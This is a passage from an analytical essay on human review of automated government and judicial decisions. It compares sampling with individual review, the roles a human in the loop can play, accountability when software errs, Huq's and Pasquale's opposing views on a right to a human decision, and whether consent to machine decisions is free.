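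Martin and colleagues want agencies to examine a random sample of the software's outputs regularly, with closer scrutiny for more autonomous systems. Under the ICO's draft guidance, such spot checks don't count as human involvement in British law. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and has 1,000 hours of officers' time to review them. Officers can spend 36 seconds on every decision, or they can review about 4,250 for 14.1 minutes each, the time the Los Angeles auditors needed. If late wages cause a wrong refusal in one of every 1,000 decisions, the smaller sample has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such case. An officer who recognises the error could lead the agency to all 100 people affected. Spending 36 seconds on every decision might help none of them.

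Sampling is the better use of those hours if the agency then corrects the rule and reopens the other refusals. Michigan's and Australia's agencies had plenty of evidence of error but took years to do this. Sampling also gives Dana no right to have her own file reviewed. A sensible law could therefore require the agency to sample decisions and also to review individual cases on request. It could require individual review in advance when a refusal would do serious harm before an appeal could be heard.

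The harder problem for Martin and colleagues is that a tool's place on their spectrum does not show how much it influences a decision. They put summarising documents near the harmless end, but a summary can determine what the officer notices. The test in *SCHUFA* avoids this mistake because it depends on how people use a score, not on what its maker calls it. The AI Act guards against the mistake less well, because a developer can conclude that a tool on the high-risk list is not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and does not profile people. A program that condensed Dana's file to "income €600, limit €200" might qualify, although an officer who read nothing else would have no reason to pay her.

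## Who answers for the decision, and is a human decision owed whatever its accuracy?

Suppose an officer reads Dana's whole file, thinks about it and still refuses the allowance. The officer took a real part in the decision but did not make it more accurate. If most reviewers correct as few errors as this one, an agency might as well stop employing them, unless they do something else that matters to claimants.

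### What is the human there for?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for often putting a person into an automated process without deciding what that person should do. They describe nine possible roles, and one person may fill several at once. The table applies these roles to an officer at Dana's agency.

| Role | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Correction | Notices that the €600 was late wages |
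| Resilience | Keeps payments going when the software breaks down |
| Justification | Gives Dana reasons she can understand and dispute |
| Dignity | Treats Dana as a person rather than a record |
| Accountability | Takes the blame if the refusal is wrong |
| Stand-in | Shows the public that the agency has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slows the agency down, so that it cannot refuse thousands of people overnight |
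| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have taken |
| Interface | Helps Dana enter her details and tells her the result |

Each role needs its own test. Error rates show whether the officer helps correct mistakes, but not whether Dana understood the refusal. An agency that hires officers to explain decisions shouldn't advertise them as protection against mistakes. The roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues point out that keeping human truck drivers would protect their jobs but might cause more accidents, and the same could be true of judges or benefits officers.

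The dignity role is the hardest to define. In the strong form of the argument, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, whereas software reduces a person to data. In the weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human matters because of what he or she does, such as considering Dana's circumstances or letting her reply. An officer who signs her refusal after four seconds has done none of this, so only the strong form could count the signature as respect. Even then, it is hard to see why Dana should feel respected by it.

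### The person nearest the mistake

The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it, bought it or decided how to use it. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold a human operator liable for accidents involving robots, rather than someone further away who could have prevented them.

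Dana's officer could easily become one. The officer signs 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If a newspaper reports Dana's case, the agency can discipline the officer for overlooking the gap in her wages, while the manager who set the daily target and the people who coded "earn" as "receive" escape criticism. The software then goes on to refuse the next carer whose wages arrive late. Crootof and colleagues suggest a fairer condition, which is that a person can legitimately answer for the final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it.

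Judges could end up in the same position. If Vos is right that a judge given 1,000 machine decisions will approve them under time pressure, that judge will answer for drafts nobody could have checked. If court managers set the workload, they should answer for it too.

The case for a named judge is still strong. In March 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that some of the city's judges were using a program called Learned Hand to draft tentative rulings. Kralik (2026), in *Keep humans on the bench*, objects to this after sixteen years as a judge in Los Angeles County. He admits that human judges get tired, believe the wrong people and make stupid mistakes. But he argues that they do so in the open, where a higher court can correct them, a disciplinary commission can bring charges, and anyone can criticise them for bias. The program combines language models from three companies, and Kralik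 asks how a litigant is supposed to find the programmers.

These forms of accountability do not all depend on having a human judge. A higher court can correct a ruling whether a person or software wrote it. Discipline does need a person, but it generally deals with misconduct rather than honest mistakes. Perhaps the most important effect comes before the ruling is issued, because a judge who will have to defend it in public has a reason to take care over it. Software has no career at risk, so it lacks that incentive.

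An agency could reproduce some of that pressure by naming a senior official who approves each version of the software, publishes its error rate and answers questions about it in parliament. Litigants would know whom to blame for a fault that affects thousands of cases. But the official still couldn't say why Dana in particular should lose her allowance unless somebody had considered her case.

Kralik also wants courts to tell litigants when a judge has used such a program, and to avoid programs that litigants cannot examine. Both demands make sense even if one disagrees with him about the technology. People cannot hold a judge to account for relying on a tool they don't know about.

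### Can a replaced model answer for its ruling?

The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* objects that a developer may replace a model before the appeal, and supports its argument with an example from medieval English law. A landowner could transfer land to a trusted person, known as a feoffee to uses, who promised to hold it for someone else's benefit. If the feoffee broke the promise, the Court of Chancery could enforce it, because the duty bound his own conscience and did not depend on any office. The preprint argues that judging also requires an answerable mind that lasts, above all when the harm is irreversible, as when a court sends someone to prison. A model that has been replaced cannot meet this requirement, because it no longer exists to owe anyone a duty.

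But public institutions have always had to answer for people who are no longer there, because the duty belongs to the institution and survives any change of staff. If Dana's officer has retired by the time of her appeal, the agency still has to defend the refusal and pay what it owes her. A court can hear an appeal against a ruling after the judge who wrote it has died. In 2026 the Australian state was still paying for Robodebt, four years after the government that introduced it lost office.

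This reply covers correction and compensation but not blame. Australia's Royal Commission could summon former officials and question them about what they had known, but nobody can shame a deleted model. A stored copy of the model may still be more useful than a retired official for finding out what went wrong, because investigators can run it again with Dana's income changed to €150, whereas the official may not remember her case.

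The institution therefore has to keep the records and the old version of the software, and it has to remain liable even when a supplier provided the software. Otherwise the institution and the supplier can each say the other is responsible, as the credit agency SCHUFA did when it said that the bank had made the decision.

### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The check was wrong, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and argues against the lesson most readers would draw from it.

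Huq writes about decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data for good predictions, such as bail and many benefit decisions. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, and therefore many contested trials. He also points out that people design and train every machine that makes these decisions, so a right to a human decision has to mean a right to have a person step in after the machine has dealt with the case.

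Huq first considers accuracy. American courts promise a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not a correct decision in every case. If a machine makes fewer errors than people do, that standard favours the machine, and adding a person may make decisions worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq acknowledges that wider differences don't prove the sentences were worse, but he also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding them.

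Huq doubts that dignity favours human decision-makers. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger size her up in a few minutes, and some users of an automated therapist say it is easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Huq replies to the argument about mercy that nobody is entitled to it. A defendant has no right to receive mercy, but could still have a right to a decision-maker who is able to consider it.

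His most original argument is that appeals could increase the total number of errors. Besides the Catherine Taylors, whose cases the machine got wrong, there will be "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it rightly refused but who appeal anyway, and some of them will win. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade reviewers to raise low grades that were correct.

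Whether they do depends on who appeals. Take the earlier example of a tribunal that hears 1,200 wrongly refused people and 2,700 rightly refused people, and corrects 960 errors. If it also grants 10 per cent of the appeals from rightly refused people, it makes 270 new errors, and the total still falls by 690. It would do net harm only if it granted more than 35 per cent of those appeals. But if only 200 wrongly refused people appeal and 160 of them win, the same 270 new errors raise the total by 110. The danger Huq identifies is real, and it is greatest where the people with the best cases are the least likely to appeal.

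Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it rates at 20 per cent go on to offend. Huq leaves much of the detail of his proposal to later work.

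This right would help Dana because her refusal came from a fault in the coded rule. She could demand that the agency repair the system, which would also help everyone else whose wages arrive late. The right would help her less if a good system had made a rare mistake in her case alone. Huq thinks an error is not in itself a wrong if the system as a whole is sound, but that is hard to accept when a person could correct the error in ten minutes.

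Huq also argues that new facts from a claimant rarely matter where the law lists the relevant facts in advance. Dana's case is a counterexample, because the €200 limit is fixed but somebody still has to decide in which week she earned the money. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more generally that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to quantify, and that this changes the decision itself. Dana's agency was supposed to assess what she had earned, but its software used the payments into her bank account instead.

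### Pasquale's four rights

Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, takes nearly the opposite view. In all but the most trivial or routine cases, he argues, a person facing the government should have four things:

- a chance to explain their case;
- a judgement by a human decision-maker;
- an explanation of that judgement;
- a right to appeal.

He thinks claimants are owed a hearing from someone who can understand from experience what it is like to be ashamed or to run out of money. He adopts Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about judge and judged changing places, and like them he values such a hearing even if it does not improve accuracy.

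Pasquale's main worry is that people will sign these rights away. He imagines a disability scheme that offers claimants an extra $20 a month. In exchange, they let the state search their social media for signs that they can work, let a machine-learning program end their benefits, and give up the right to appeal. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a government cannot grant an entitlement on terms that let it withdraw the entitlement without due process. A side deal like this one might get round that ruling, because the claimant would appear to have chosen it.

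Such a choice also affects people who refuse. Pasquale borrows an example from the legal scholar Scott Peppet. When a few job applicants put their grades on their CVs, only they benefit. Once half of applicants do so, employers start to suspect the rest, and soon nearly everyone has to disclose. Similarly, officials might suspect that a claimant who insists on a human hearing has something to hide, and a program could learn to treat the refusal as a warning sign. Pasquale therefore wants courts to strike down these bargains, even if claimants would, by some calculations, be better off with them.

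His own examples show how little thought can go into a human decision. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an American court accepted a system in which a member of the immigration appeals board had dealt with more than fifty cases in one day, at about ten minutes each. An Australian judge, however, found that 43 minutes was too short for a minister to think properly about two cases with more than 700 pages of material. Pasquale warns officials that if they stop thinking about cases, they will struggle to explain why software should not replace them.

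### An accurate machine or an inaccurate human?

The two positions are easiest to compare in extreme cases. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to an allowance. A machine would wrongly refuse 1 per cent of them, and officers working without it would wrongly refuse 10 per cent. As in the earlier example, 12 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal and 80 per cent of those win, so appeals correct 9.6 per cent of the errors.

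| System | Wrong refusals | Left after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, with no human and no appeal | 100 | 100 |
| Machine, with appeals to a human | 100 | About 90 |
| Officers, with appeals to a human | 1,000 | About 904 |

Huq would choose the machine and would probably spend money on improving it before funding appeals. Pasquale would reject the machine in the first row. On a strict reading, he would also reject the one in the second, since he wants a person to decide before someone loses a benefit. The officers can satisfy all four rights on his list while being wrong ten times as often, because accuracy is not one of them.

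More than 800 additional people would go without their allowance in the third row than in the second. That is a serious harm to accept for a human first decision, particularly when everyone in the second row can still ask for a human decision. Pasquale's position is stronger against the first row, where the 100 people have nobody to turn to and the agency may never learn about them.

The comparison also assumes that the agency knows its machine is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Agencies have been badly mistaken about such error rates, so Green would require them to prove that a system works before they use it. A claimant who insists on a human decision may simply doubt the agency's figure.

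The answer changes again when a decision assigns blame. Suppose nine out of ten claimants whose records do not match have cheated, and an agency fines all of them on that basis. The tenth was honest but pays the same fine, so she gained nothing by being honest. Huq accepts that statistical evidence of this kind is a poor basis for deterring people, and perhaps for blaming them, though he thinks most government uses of machine learning avoid this problem because they are predictions. Michigan's fraud findings did not avoid it. Huq and Pasquale are therefore closer on punishment than they seem, and they disagree mainly about serious but fairly rule-bound decisions made in large numbers, such as Dana's.

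### Is consent free when the alternative is a long wait?

Vos sees no reason in principle why competent businesses should not agree to let a machine decide their disputes, but he thinks courts should not impose a machine's decision on people who have not given free and fully informed consent. He notes that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them without human intervention, and that its users accept this. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos doubts that an AI could ever be one, though he says some disagree. In his view, only legislation could remove the right to a human judge, and lawmakers would then have to decide whether to keep a final appeal to a human judge.

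Vos expects many litigants to choose the machine once it has proved reliable, because it could decide a case in minutes instead of months or years, at little or no cost. For two companies arguing over the value of shares, this looks like an ordinary commercial choice.

Someone with no money may have to accept a machine's decision even when a tribunal would award her more on average. Suppose Dana's allowance is worth €80 a week for two years, or €8,320. A tribunal would hear her case in a year, with an 80 per cent chance that she wins and receives everything owed. A machine would decide today, with a 60 per cent chance of the same award. On average the tribunal is worth €6,656 to her and the machine €4,992, but she may still have to choose the machine if she cannot pay next month's rent. We could tell from her signed consent that she is short of money, but not whether she trusts the software.

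The government is also partly responsible for the wait. The same article of the Convention guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time". A state that lets delays grow and then offers a machine to shorten them is asking people to give up one part of a right to get another. Kralik makes a similar point about California, where he thinks the courts need at least 100 more judges. In his view, the people whose policies created the workload should pay for enough judges to handle it.

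But banning the machine would not shorten Dana's wait. A better offer would let her take the quick decision and keep her place in the tribunal's queue. If the machine awarded the allowance, she could start paying her rent, and if it refused, she would be no worse off. The state would save less than it hoped, but it would no longer need to ask whether she consented freely, because she would have given up nothing.

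### Do people think machine decisions are fair?

Lord Sumption predicted that people would accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. Research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, gives his prediction some support, because decisions seemed less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them. But perceived legitimacy depended much more on whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party.

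In research by Tom Tyler, which Abiri cites, people accepted even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explained them clearly and was neutral and respectful. It is less certain that people who have had a hearing are more likely to obey the law afterwards, and Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence for this. Tyler studied human authorities such as the police and courts, so his work doesn't show that people would welcome a machine's explanation as much as a judge's.

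Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker depends on what people are used to, and that treatment that seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to the next generation.

These perceptions matter in practice. Abiri argues that an accurate system can still fail if the people under it do not accept its right to decide, because they may resist it or stop cooperating. Huq describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. Residents may have preferred the human decisions that replaced it, but those decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

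People can also be satisfied with a process that treats them badly. A hearing may make them feel better treated even if nothing said there can change the result, and a fluent explanation may persuade Dana that her refusal was correct. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human in the loop could make decisions seem more legitimate whether or not the reasons that person gives are accurate. An agency that measured only satisfaction would have an incentive to improve its letters rather than its software.

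To check for this, the agency could send test cases through its own hearings. In half of them, the claimant would explain that the €600 was four weeks' wages and attach the payslips. In the other half, the claimant would speak just as politely but offer nothing relevant. If both groups lost equally often, the hearings would not help people like Dana, even if the process felt fair to them.
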